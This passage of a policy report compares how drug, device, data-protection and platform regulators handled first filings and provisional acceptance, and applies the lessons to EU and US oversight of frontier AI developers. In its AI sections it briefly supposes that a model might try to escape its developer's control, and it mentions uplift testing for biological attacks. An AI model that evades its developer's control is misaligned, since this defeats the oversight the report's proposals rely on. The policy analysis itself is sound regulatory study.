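Makena was on the market for twelve years. The FDA waited eight years for the trial result and then took four more to act on it. By 2019 the drug had brought in more than $1 billion, as Brennan noted, so each year of delay was valuable to its owner.

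At the hearing, even the company agreed that the trial had not confirmed the benefit. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, records that the advisers voted 15 to 0 that it had not. Withdrawal was still in dispute because, under the law, the FDA "may" withdraw a drug whose trial has failed but does not have to. The company, by then called Covis, proposed keeping Makena on sale for a narrower group of high-risk women while it ran another trial. The FDA's drug centre replied that the failed trial showed no effect in any of the subgroups it had examined.

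Early approval had also weakened the trial. The company said it had struggled to recruit high-risk American women because they could already get the drug, according to Pink Sheet's *AMAG's Makena*. A patient representative among the advisers said that if a trial had offered her a random chance of receiving Makena while it was on sale, "I would find a way to get it." Most participants instead came from Russia and Ukraine, and Covis then argued that the trial had failed because its participants were at lower risk.

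Fortune (2023) described Makena's withdrawal as the first time the FDA had formally forced a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data. In earlier cases, companies gave up their products once the agency made clear that it would act. Some may have done so because they expected to lose, in which case the FDA's power to force a withdrawal was useful before the agency first used it. But Makena's owner gained considerable time by refusing to give up the drug.

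### Starting the trial before approval

In December 2022, while the Makena case was still open, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. FDA guidance had already recommended this but gave the agency limited leverage, according to Pink Sheet. Congress also let the FDA set enrolment targets and deadlines for the trial, required companies to report progress about every six months, and changed the withdrawal procedure for later cases.

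In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA explained when it would count a trial as "underway". The company must have begun enrolling patients, set a completion date consistent with diligent work, and made enough progress for that date to be believable. The agency suggests agreeing on benchmarks in advance, such as the number of active trial sites. It allows exceptions, including for some very rare diseases.

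Some evidence suggests that starting confirmatory trials early helps. FDA data on cancer drugs showed that accelerated approvals were converted to regular approval nearly two years sooner if the confirmatory trial was already under way at the time of accelerated approval. Part of that difference is automatic, because a trial that starts earlier will usually finish earlier. Part may also arise because companies that start early have more money or more confidence in their drug. But finishing earlier still shortens the time patients spend on an unproven drug.

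Makena's confirmatory trial began fifteen months before the drug was approved and still took almost nine years, so an early start was not enough. The FDA's draft guidance has a better remedy for such cases, which is to require full enrolment before approval if patients would be hard to recruit afterwards. However, this remedy also makes patients outside the trial wait longest for the drug.

None of these conditions applies when the FDA accepts a surrogate as sufficient for regular approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports a study which found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals based on surrogates, for expanded uses of the drugs. A regulator can set strict terms for provisional acceptance but make most of its decisions without applying them.

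### Yearly renewal in the EU

The EU has had a similar route, called conditional marketing authorisation, since 2006. The company agrees to "specific obligations", usually further trials. Its authorisation ends after one year unless the authorities renew it, so each year the company has to apply for renewal and the European Medicines Agency reviews its progress. In the United States, by contrast, a provisional approval continues until the FDA withdraws it.

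In practice, officials have usually renewed conditional authorisations. In its review of the first ten years, the agency counted 30 of them up to June 2016. Eleven had become standard authorisations, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons. The authorities had not revoked or suspended any.

Translarna, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how long yearly renewal can go on. The EU authorised it conditionally in 2014. The next large trial missed its main goal, but the agency renewed the authorisation and asked for another trial, which also missed its main goal. The agency recommended against renewal in 2023, but the European Commission asked it to look again, and the authorisation did not end until March 2025. A yearly expiry date forces officials to look at the evidence, but it doesn't make refusal easier. In this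 case, refusal meant taking away a drug that families wanted for children who had few alternatives.

### Clearing a device because it resembles another

Congress set up the modern system for regulating medical devices in 1976. It required makers of new high-risk devices to prove that the devices were safe and effective, a process called premarket approval. Devices already on sale could stay on the market. To let newcomers compete with them, Congress also allowed companies to sell a new device that was "substantially equivalent" to an older one, called the predicate.

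An FDA reviewer first asks whether the new device has the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests are often enough, and most applications contain no clinical trial. After clearance, the device can serve as a predicate for later devices.

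Reviewers compare each new device with its predicate, so small declines can accumulate. Suppose reviewers accept each new artificial joint as equivalent even though it sheds 5 percent more metal a year than its predicate. The tenth successor then sheds about 63 percent more than the original. Each reviewer made a reasonable decision, but none compared the tenth successor with the original. In practice many changes are improvements, but nothing in the procedure corrects a series of small declines. The original may never have passed a safety test either, because Congress let devices already on the market in 1976 stay there without one.

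### The ancestors of a hip implant

In 2013 Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced such a chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*. The implant was the ASR XL, which had a metal ball moving in a metal socket. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, made it and began selling it in the United States in 2005 without first testing it in a clinical trial. Its chain of predicates went back more than five decades through 95 devices, including early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned.

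Metal particles from DePuy's ASR hip implant could damage the surrounding tissue. National registries of hip operations in Australia and Britain showed how often surgeons had to replace the implant, which in the British data was about 13 percent of the time within five years. DePuy recalled the ASR in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted it in about 93,000 people worldwide. In 2013 the company agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle the claims of about 8,000 American patients.

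In 2016 the FDA began to require full premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements. It had classified them as high-risk long before, but the law let companies keep using the 510(k) route for older device types like these until the agency formally required full applications. The exception was supposed to be temporary, but it had no end date.

Kushal Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied the 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that were subject to the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44 percent) had a predicate with a serious recall. Predicates with a serious recall were 6.4 times as likely as similar predicates without one to have a descendant that also had a serious recall. Matching may not fully account for the fact that some kinds of device are more dangerous than others. Still, a recall was a strong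 warning about the devices that followed, and the rules did not require the FDA to act on it.

### Trying to retire old predicates

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government on health, to review the 510(k) route. The institute reported in 2011 that the route could not check safety and effectiveness as long as the legal test was equivalence, because most of the original predicates had never been checked for either. It advised the agency to design a replacement rather than repair the route. It also said there was too little information to judge whether the devices on sale were generally unsafe. The FDA replied that it did not think the route should be eliminated.

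The agency has since tried to move companies away from old predicates without forcing them. In November 2018 it said almost a fifth of clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old, and it proposed naming such devices on its website. Critics objected that age is a poor measure of quality, since an old design may have a long record of safe use. In 2019 the FDA began letting makers of some well-understood devices show instead that their products meet published performance criteria. In September 2023 it issued draft guidance recommending predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

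A company can decline these suggestions. By law, a device stops being a valid predicate only if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. Most recalls are voluntary, so a recalled device can usually still serve as a predicate. Replacing the legal test would take an act of Congress, and thousands of companies have built their products and plans around it.

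The route also has advantages. The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year this way, many of them minor variations on familiar products, and requiring a clinical trial for each would delay useful improvements and favour large companies. Most of the devices cause no serious trouble. Ralph Hall, a law professor who has also worked with the device industry, calculated that fewer than 1 percent of 510(k) submissions led to a recall of the most serious class. Diana Zuckerman and colleagues found in 2011 that 80 of 113 such recalls over five years involved 510(k) devices, but a large share would be expected because most reviewed devices take this route. Resemblance to a product with a good record is reasonable evidence for a device whose failure would be mild and quickly visible, but it was poor evidence for an implant that took years to fail and needed surgery to remove.

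### A deadline or a precedent

When the FDA grants a drug accelerated approval, it states what remains unproven, which trial should settle it and when the trial is due. A 510(k) clearance for a device leaves no such obligation, and manufacturers can cite it to support clearing later devices. Both routes have let poor products stay on sale for years. But an inspector general could count the overdue drug trials from a public database, whereas Ardaugh and colleagues had to reconstruct half a century of paperwork to find out what one device clearance was based on.

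The EU Code's "safe reference models", which spare a developer some duties for a similar new model, work much like predicates. Reference models that went on sale before the Code need no risk assessment under it, so their position is similar to that of the devices of 1976.

Accelerated approval is harder to transfer to AI, because no controlled trial supports a claim that a model is safe. A drug company can give a drug to a randomly chosen half of the patients and compare deaths between the two groups. Nobody can run the same comparison for catastrophes by releasing a model to half the world. A year without a disaster is also weak evidence of safety, since a model with a 5 percent chance of causing one that year would have a 95 percent chance of not causing one.

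Developers can run controlled trials on narrower questions, such as whether novices plan a biological attack better with a model than without it. These trials measure a surrogate, the quality of a plan or of laboratory work, and no later trial will measure the real outcome. A regulator could still set a deadline for better evidence, but it would be asking for a stronger surrogate, as the FDA did in many of the cases that Gyawali and colleagues criticised.

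AI models also change faster than drugs. According to the FDA, cancer drugs take a median of about three years to go from accelerated approval to a confirmed benefit, and the drug stays the same throughout. A developer may change or replace a model several times in that period, so a trial of that length would produce results for a product that hardly anyone still used.

The moral argument for early access is also weaker for AI. A patient with advanced cancer can accept an uncertain drug because the alternative is worse and the risk is mostly the patient's own. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the victims never agreed to the risk and may never have used the model.

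Finally, the FDA has the most influence over a company just before approval, when the company badly wants a decision, which is why Congress moved the start of the confirmatory trial to that point. AI regulators have no such moment, because developers don't need their approval to release a model. To get better evidence, they have to demand it from a company whose product is already on sale, as the FDA did with Makena.

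## What did data protection and platform regulators learn from their first rounds?

AI developers can release a model without a regulator's approval. Companies that handle personal data or run large online platforms in the EU also assess their own risks in writing and then proceed unless a regulator objects, but their regulators have had longer to learn. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and the first platforms assessed their risks under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2023.

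### Impact assessments that regulators seldom read

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk, as the law firm Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* explains. A hospital that plans to analyse its patients' records with new software would probably need one. In it, the hospital would describe its planned use of the data, explain why that use is necessary, assess the risks to patients and set out its safeguards.

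The organisation then keeps the document. Under Article 36, it has to consult the regulator before using the data only if the assessment shows a high risk that it can't reduce. The regulator normally has eight weeks to give written advice. Organisations seldom use this procedure, partly because the duty arises only when an organisation concludes that its own safeguards are inadequate. One that overrates its safeguards therefore doesn't have to consult the regulator, who might have caught the mistake. A regulator can also demand an assessment during an investigation, but by then the organisation is usually already using the data.

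In guidelines from 2017, the national regulators listed nine signs of high risk, such as systematic monitoring or data about vulnerable people, and advised that an assessment would usually be needed if two were present. Organisations could use any method that met the criteria in an annex. The regulators encouraged them to publish at least a summary, but the law doesn't require this. Most assessments stay private, so outsiders can judge only the few that organisations release or that come up in court. Researchers therefore can't grade a whole round of them the way SaferAI graded the AI Frameworks.

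Regulators took eight years to produce a common format for assessments. In July 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, promised to make the GDPR easier to comply with. In April 2026 it published a template, which EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) says is meant to help organisations structure and harmonise their assessments. Reed Smith's *One template to rule them all* (2026) calls it the first harmonised template since the duty began and says it could become the "gold standard". It is still a first version, was open for comments until 9 June 2026, and is optional for organisations, according to CADE's *The European Data Protection Board introduces template* (2026).

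EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) starts with headings for basic facts, including who controls the data, the purposes, any secondary uses and the systems involved. Common headings make assessments easier to compare, and a regulator can set them without deciding how much risk is acceptable. But many organisations now have years of assessments in their own formats and would have to rewrite them. The AI Office avoided much of this problem because the EU Code listed the parts of a Framework and a Model Report before companies filed any. It also receives these documents automatically, whereas a data protection regulator usually has to ask for assessments.

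### Consent banners

EU law generally requires websites to get visitors' consent to track them for advertising. The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous choice made through a clear act, and it rules out pre-ticked boxes. Many site owners bought ready-made software to show consent pop-ups and record visitors' answers.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined this software in September 2019, sixteen months after the GDPR took effect. The researchers used a program to visit the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK and collect the designs of 680 pop-ups from the five most common suppliers. They then tested whether the pop-ups met three conditions that they considered the legal minimum.

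| Condition | Sites that failed it |
|---|---|
| The visitor consents through a clear act, such as clicking a button | 32.5% |
| Refusing everything is as easy as accepting everything | 87.4% |
| No optional box is ticked in advance | 56.2% |
| At least one of the three | 88.2% |

Half the sites had no button to reject all tracking, and about one in six treated visiting the site as consent. Actual compliance was probably lower than the 11.8 percent that passed, because the program couldn't check other requirements, such as whether the information was clear. Among sites that listed the outside companies receiving data, the median number was 315. Reading a site's descriptions of these companies would have taken about 32 minutes on average.

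The researchers then tested how much the design of a pop-up affected consent. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that showed them eight versions during their normal browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, while offering detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The participants were few and mostly students, so the exact figures may not hold for other people. A large effect is still plausible, because each person saw all the designs and in 93 percent of cases they never went beyond the first page.

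Organisations often copy one another when they are unsure what the law requires, but that explains only part of this. The GDPR explicitly banned pre-ticked boxes, yet more than half the sites used them while regulators weren't enforcing the ban. Site owners also had a reason to prefer the unlawful designs, which produced more consent and so more data for advertising.

The suppliers mattered too. Of the 80 sites that met all three conditions, 73 used software from one supplier, Quantcast. Only 7 of the 401 sites that used the other four suppliers passed. Popular set-up tools let site owners choose implied consent even after asking the software to check for visitors from the EU. Nouwens and colleagues suggested that regulators concentrate on the suppliers, because correcting one product could fix thousands of websites. In AI, the equivalent might be an outside evaluator whose tests several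 developers use, or a popular template like METR's.

### The industry's shared consent framework

Many of these pop-ups use the Transparency and Consent Framework, a voluntary standard run by IAB Europe, a trade body for online advertising. The pop-up stores the visitor's choices in a string of characters called the TC String. Advertising companies use this string in the automatic auctions that sell ad space while a page loads. IAB Europe launched the framework in April 2018, and the dispute over it began in 2019, according to Lewis Silkin's *Belgian Market Court upholds €250,000 fine against IAB for GDPR violations* (2025).

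In February 2022 the Belgian Data Protection Authority ruled that the framework broke the GDPR, partly because IAB Europe had no legal ground for processing people's recorded preferences. The authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to propose an action plan. All the other EU regulators concerned endorsed the decision. IAB Europe appealed to Belgium's Market Court, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the TC String was personal data and whether IAB Europe was legally responsible for it.

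In January 2023, before the Court of Justice had answered, the authority approved the action plan and set a six-month deadline. IAB Europe appealed against the approval as well, and the authority agreed to suspend the deadline. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the string can be personal data. It also ruled that IAB Europe can share responsibility for users' preferences, though not necessarily for what advertisers do with people's data afterwards.

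The Market Court applied that ruling in May 2025, and both sides publicly claimed victory. IAB Europe (2025) announced that the court had annulled the authority's decision and confirmed IAB Europe's limited role. Debusseré and Roex, writing for the complainants in *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025*, replied that the court "did not annul" the decision and had upheld every violation the complainants alleged. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) reconciles most of the two accounts. The court annulled the decision for procedural reasons but confirmed the violations and the fine. It rejected the authority's view that IAB Europe was also responsible for the advertising auctions.

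In January 2026 the Market Court annulled the authority's approval of the action plan, partly because several measures assumed the wider responsibility. According to IAB Europe (2026), the court also found that the authority had not let the trade body comment before approving the plan. The authority therefore had to reconsider the remedies almost four years after its first decision.

The judgments concern version 2.0 of the framework, but in the meantime IAB Europe had voluntarily introduced parts of the plan in version 2.2. PPC Land's *Belgian court hands IAB Europe a major TCF win* reports that advertising companies using that version can no longer personalise ads on any legal ground other than consent. The new version also replaced legal text with plainer descriptions and made it easier to withdraw consent. The authority's pressure seems to have helped users before the courts settled the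 case, although IAB Europe chose which changes to make early.

Townsend Feehan, IAB Europe's chief executive, argued in Digiday's *‘It was surprising’* that the authority should have issued guidance on the framework. An early policy discussion, she said, "would have saved a lot of wear and tear". She had an interest in avoiding a fine, and the banners Nouwens and colleagues found suggest that many websites would have ignored advice. But she also pointed out that the authority had to show that IAB Europe was legally responsible for something before it could take enforcement action. Much of the litigation was about that question, which the authority could have left aside if it had issued guidance instead.

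The timing also caused trouble, because the authority approved remedies whose scope depended on a question already before the EU's highest court. The AI Office could face the same problem if it orders OpenAI or Anthropic to change how they contain models during tests when no court has yet decided whether the AI Act's research exemption covers those tests. It could start with measures that would be lawful however the court rules, as IAB Europe did when it chose which changes to make early.

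### Meta's contract with its users

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal ground to use personal data, such as the person's consent or the need to use the data to perform a contract with them. EDPB's *Binding Decision 4/2022* (2023) records an objection in which the Austrian regulator said Meta switched its ground for targeted advertising from consent to contract on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. The complaint about Instagram alleged that users had to accept the new terms or delete their accounts.

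Ireland's regulator led the case because Meta has its European headquarters there, and its draft decision accepted the switch. The regulator reasoned that Instagram's terms described a personalised service with "relevant" advertising, so a reasonable user would see the advertising as part of the core bargain. On that view, Meta needed the data to fulfil the contract. The European board had said in its 2019 guidelines that targeted advertising is generally not necessary for a contract of this kind. The Irish regulator replied that guidelines are helpful but don't settle a specific case.

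This reasoning is weak because a company writes its own terms. If it can make personal data necessary for a service just by describing the service as personalised, it can largely decide what the law allows it to do. A similar problem arises when an AI developer sets its own risk thresholds and an official checks only whether the developer met them.

Regulators in ten other countries objected to the Instagram draft, nine of them on this point. In December 2022 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) overruled the Irish regulator, finding that advertising was not a core element of the services and that Meta had used people's data unlawfully. The board also ordered higher fines (EDPB, *Facebook and Instagram decisions*, 2023). The Facebook fine rose from the Irish regulator's proposed maximum of €36 million to €210 million, and the Instagram fine rose from a proposed maximum of €23 million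 to €180 million. Meta had three months to comply.

Meta then turned to a third ground, its "legitimate interest" in advertising, and Norway's regulator asked the board for urgent action. In October 2023 the board told the Irish regulator to ban Meta from relying on either contract or legitimate interest for such advertising, and the ban followed on 10 November (EDPB, 2023). By then, five and a half years after its first switch, Meta had announced that users would have to consent or pay for a subscription, according to Lewis Silkin's *EDPB set to ban Meta's personalised advertising* (2023).

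| | Shared consent framework | Meta's contract ground |
|---|---|---|
| In use from | April 2018 | 25 May 2018 |
| First decision against it | February 2022 | December 2022 |
| Fines, including for other violations | €250,000 | €390 million |
| What undoing it took | A ruling by the EU court and two by a Belgian court, with the remedies still unsettled in January 2026 | A ruling by the European board, then an urgent ban in November 2023 |

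Meta's practice would have lasted longer if the Irish regulator had reviewed the case alone. Under the AI Act, only the Commission enforces the rules for frontier models, so no group of national regulators can overrule the AI Office if it accepts a weak argument. The AI Office could ask its Scientific Panel to challenge a draft assessment before a company learns the outcome, but the panel's advice would not be binding.

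The Irish inquiry was also too narrow for the board to fully correct. The complaint had raised Meta's use of sensitive data, but the Irish regulator hadn't examined it, so the board lacked the facts to rule on it and had to order a new investigation. A second reviewer can quickly correct the first one's reasoning, but gathering evidence the first one never asked for takes much longer.

### Yearly risk reports from large platforms

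The DSA's risk reports are the closest parallel to AI filings. The law applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include illegal content, threats to fundamental rights, effects on elections, and harm to children or public health. The companies must then take reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find.

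An independent audit organisation checks each company's compliance every year. The company sends its risk report and the audit to the Commission and to the national regulator where it is based, and publishes versions of both. A month after it receives the audit, it must publish what it has done about the auditor's recommendations. The DSA therefore gives outsiders much more to read than the EU Code does.

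Nineteen services published their first risk reports and audits in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, found that these documents fell far short of the law's potential. Most paid too little attention to how a platform's design creates risk. They were also vague about the data, measurements and methods behind their conclusions, which outsiders couldn't check without access to the platforms' data.

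The institute made these criticisms of both the companies' own reports and the independent audits, so the audits had not filled the gaps in the reports. This is understandable, because when nobody has settled what a good risk assessment contains, an auditor can confirm that a company carried out an assessment and followed its own procedure, but has little basis for calling the result inadequate.

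Later rounds changed less than critics had hoped. In *From First to Second Iteration*, Liberties and EPD, which campaign for civil liberties and democracy, compared what platforms reported about elections and public debate in the first two published rounds. The two organisations judged the second round to be "a consolidation rather than a step in a learning process". They warned that the Commission's enforcement approach could entrench reports written to show compliance and give platforms little reason to redesign their services. They asked platforms to disclose measurable indicators of whether their safeguards worked, and the Commission to clarify the methods it expected.

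The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, another campaign group, reviewed three rounds from 2023 to 2025 and found five major gaps. It doubted that the reports in their current form would provide meaningful transparency, according to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*. Such groups want platforms to change in ways that others may reasonably oppose, so their verdict on whether the rounds produced learning is partly political. Their request for indicators is easier to accept, because without indicators neither critics nor supporters can show whether a safeguard works.

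### What the regulators published

The DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, to publish a report each year in cooperation with the Commission. It must identify the most prominent and recurrent risks and the "best practices" for reducing them. The first report appeared on 18 November 2025, about a year after the platforms published their first documents. Scott (2025) noted in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that the second round of documents was then only weeks from publication. The companies had already finished the work that the report could have helped them improve.

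The first report covered risks to mental health and children, among others, and the effects of new technologies such as generative AI, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. The report also described the platforms' safeguards, but did not call any of them good or best practice. Some readers still saw it as favourable. In the headline of *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*, Agence Europe wrote that the Commission considered the platforms' management of the risks "generally effective".

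The European Board for Digital Services (2026) tried harder to prevent this in the second report, published on 1 July 2026. It wrote that "nothing in this report should be interpreted as guidance" for complying with the rules on risk, or as an assessment of any platform's compliance. It repeated that the safeguards it described were not necessarily good practice, and added that it would try to identify best practices in later editions, once regulators had more experience.

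The second edition covers 25 services and makes two useful changes. It groups some safeguards by type of service, so an online shop can see what other shops do without reading through measures designed for social networks. It still relies heavily on the platforms' own reports, but it also includes risks the platforms had not identified if several independent experts had corroborated them.

This caution limits what companies can learn from the reports. The second report often introduces a safeguard with the words "some providers mentioned", without naming the companies or showing that the safeguard works. For example, it says that some search engines move harmful results down the page instead of removing them, but not whether that is enough. After two editions, companies have an official catalogue of one another's practices but no indication of which to avoid. A hurried compliance team could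 easily treat the catalogue as a list of approved options despite the disclaimers.

The regulators could have described common failings without endorsing any practice, as the US bank agencies did in their 2014 letters. The Commission has also given firmer advice under a different article of the DSA. In July 2025 it issued guidelines on protecting children online, which it uses as a benchmark for supervision and enforcement. A platform can therefore find out more easily what the Commission expects of its privacy settings for children than of its risk assessment.

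### The first penalty for a poor assessment

On 28 May 2026, the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for its 2024 risk assessment. This was the first decision of non-compliance under the DSA's rules on risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about its own service, seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and did not properly assess how its recommendations and its payments to influencers could spread those products.

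The first and third faults match the Knight-Georgetown Institute's criticisms of the first published round. Outsiders who could read the reports had identified their main weaknesses before the Commission issued a penalty over a later one. This is a practical reason to publish filings, particularly when the regulator has few staff.

To establish the second fault, the Commission needed evidence from outside the assessment. An independent testing organisation bought products on Temu for the Commission. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained harmful levels of chemicals or had loose parts that could suffocate a child. Data from customs and product safety authorities also showed high rates of non-compliance in the categories tested. The Commission could compare what Temu had written with what a customer would receive, so it didn't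 need agreement on what an ideal risk assessment looks like.

Temu called the fine disproportionate. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Temu Fined €200 Million by EU Over Dangerous Toys, Chargers* (2026), it said the decision concerned its first assessment and "does not reflect the current state of our systems", which it said it had since strengthened. The Commission had also considered an interim report from 2025. Still, Temu's complaint reflects a difficulty with yearly filings. The decision came 19 months after the Commission opened formal proceedings, which is long enough for a company to write a new assessment and argue that the old one no longer matters.

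A later improvement doesn't excuse a poor first assessment, because a regulator that accepted this defence could never penalise one. But the remedy has to fit the company's current practice. The Commission gave Temu until 28 August 2026 to submit an action plan. The Board then had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission had another month to adopt a final decision and set a timetable for the changes.

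Other platforms may also learn from the decision that influencer marketing can be a risk, which they could not have learned from the Board's catalogue. Catalina Goanta, a law professor at Utrecht University, told Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, that the Commission had for the first time recognised it as a possible risk factor under the DSA. Any large marketplace that pays influencers now has reason to assess those payments, even if none of its competitors does.

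The AI Office could investigate a developer's claims in the same way, but only for some risks. If a developer states in its Model Report that a model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, independent testers can try to make it do so, much as the mystery shoppers bought chargers. But the Office has no comparable test for a claim that a model would never try to escape its developer's control.

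## Should first filings be accepted as provisional?

Temu objected that the Commission had fined it over its first risk assessment. Most frontier AI developers had less reason to worry about their first filings, because the Commission had promised signatories of the EU Code a lenient first year. That leniency was a form of provisional acceptance, which means treating a filing as sufficient for a stated time or on stated conditions, without approving its method.

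### The EU's good-faith year

The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties in the year after August 2025. It explained in two sets of questions and answers how it would treat signatories during that year, but it promised more in one than in the other.

In its general answers about the Code, the European Commission says that if signatories do not fully implement every commitment "immediately after signing", the AI Office would not regard them as having broken the Code and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". In its answers for companies thinking of signing, it says that the Office "will not necessarily consider them to have broken their commitments under the code". The word "necessarily" leaves room for exceptions, and this version promises nothing about the Act, so a company's lawyers would naturally quote the first.

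In both versions the Office "will consider them to act in good faith", so a company doesn't have to show good faith. Neither version makes the leniency depend on a company listing what it has not yet done. The European Commission (2025) came closer to setting that condition in its July guidelines, which asked providers that expected difficulties to tell the Office "how and when" they would take the necessary steps. But the Commission treats what it learns in supervision as confidential, so outsiders can't see which companies sent such plans or what dates they gave.

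The leniency was to end on 2 August 2026, when, according to the general answers, the Commission would start enforcing full compliance with fines. The guidelines add that the lack of enforcement before then "does not put into question the applicability of the obligations". Adherence to the Code is also not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Companies that did not sign got no such promise. The Commission expects them to report how they comply, for instance through a gap analysis that compares their measures with those in the Code. It also warned that they might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A regulator may learn more from a gap analysis than from a signatory's Framework, because the analysis shows what the company leaves out. The Commission could have asked signatories for a gap analysis too, in return for its leniency.

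The Commission also had a political reason to be generous. Luca Bertuzzi, who covered AI for the news service MLex, said in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025) that the Commission needed signatures to show that the AI Act was not an obstacle to innovation. He said officials first proposed the grace period in private meetings with developers and admitted it publicly only after press reports.

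### Five possible responses

A regulator that receives a weak first filing has more choices than passing or failing it.

| Response | Effect on learning | Effect on safety | Effect on lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Companies learn nothing about their mistakes | None | High risk, because others may read silence as consent |
| Receipt without approval | The regulator can study the filing and criticise it later | None by itself | Lower risk, if companies can't present the receipt as approval |
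| Time-limited acceptance | Officials can compare two versions by a known date | Weak practice may continue until that date | Low risk if the date holds, high if officials keep extending it |
| Conditional acceptance with dated repairs | Officials see whether each repair happened and worked | Improves on the points named | Low risk on those points, but the rest may look approved |
| Rejection | Companies learn what fails, but may write more guardedly | Improves if the company repairs the fault or stops | Low risk for the rejected practice, though others may copy whatever passes |

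A regulator needs no legal tool to stay silent about a filing, and silence is the default in California, where developers don't have to send their Frameworks to the state. If a legislature wanted the regulator to acknowledge filings without approving them, it could borrow from American securities law. A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the U.S. Code's *Taking effect of registration statements and amendments thereto*, the statement takes effect by default on the twentieth day after filing, although companies usually postpone that date so that SEC staff can comment first.

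Under Section 23 of the Securities Act of 1933, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Unlawful representations*, the filing or taking effect of a registration statement does not mean that the SEC has found it accurate or "passed upon the merits" of the shares. Telling a buyer otherwise is illegal. A similar section of the Securities Exchange Act extends the principle to a "failure to act" by the regulator.

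A similar sentence would be easy to add to SB 53 or New York's rules. A developer could still say that it had filed a Framework, but not that the state was satisfied with it. The rule would not stop a rival from copying the Framework, since the rival's lawyer could still see that nobody had objected to it. It would work best against advertising that claims state approval and against a company's later claim in court that officials had agreed.

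To accept filings for a limited time, a regulator could use something like the SEC's no-action letters. A company that is unsure whether a plan would break securities law can describe it to SEC staff and request a letter. If staff agree, they reply that they would not recommend enforcement on the facts described. The SEC's *No Action Letters* explains that staff may let other companies in substantially similar circumstances rely on a letter, and that staff can change their position later. FERC, the US energy regulator, clarified in *Informal Staff Advice on Regulatory Requirements* (2005) that companies could request such letters from its staff too.

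An AI regulator could send a developer a letter saying that, until a set date, it will not act against the developer's method for estimating risk, provided the developer has described its tests truthfully. The letter should probably apply only to that developer. If rivals could also rely on it, one company's temporary method could become the industry's usual one within months.

An expiry date helps only if officials are willing to let the provisional acceptance lapse. In 2017 SEC staff issued a temporary letter to help American brokers deal with new EU rules on paying for investment research. It was due to expire in July 2020, but staff extended it by three years before letting it lapse in July 2023. Officials faced the same temptation to extend with the EU's conditional drug authorisations, which they usually renewed. A regulator could make extensions harder by requiring new evidence from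 the company and publishing its own reasons for agreeing.

The AI Office already has a power suited to conditional acceptance. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can open a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting measures. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. A developer might commit, for example, to have an outside team test its containment by March. A company could present the declaration as approval of the rest of its filing, so the Commission should limit it to the risk that the commitments address. Accelerated approval of drugs also combines early acceptance with conditions that have deadlines, but the FDA can set those conditions before a drug is sold.

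Rejection is the hardest of the five to use. A statute let US bank regulators find a plan "not credible", with penalties attached. None of the AI laws has an equivalent for a Framework. The AI Office would have to show that the provider had breached Article 55, and California would need a new law. Regulators also need staff who can defend a rejection in court. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, judged the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

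### What acceptance binds a regulator to

In both American and EU law, a regulator that has accepted a practice can usually require something better from then on. The main danger is that it may be unable to punish a company for having followed the practice it accepted. That is a narrower problem than losing the right to ask for more, a fear that may make officials hesitate to accept anything provisionally.

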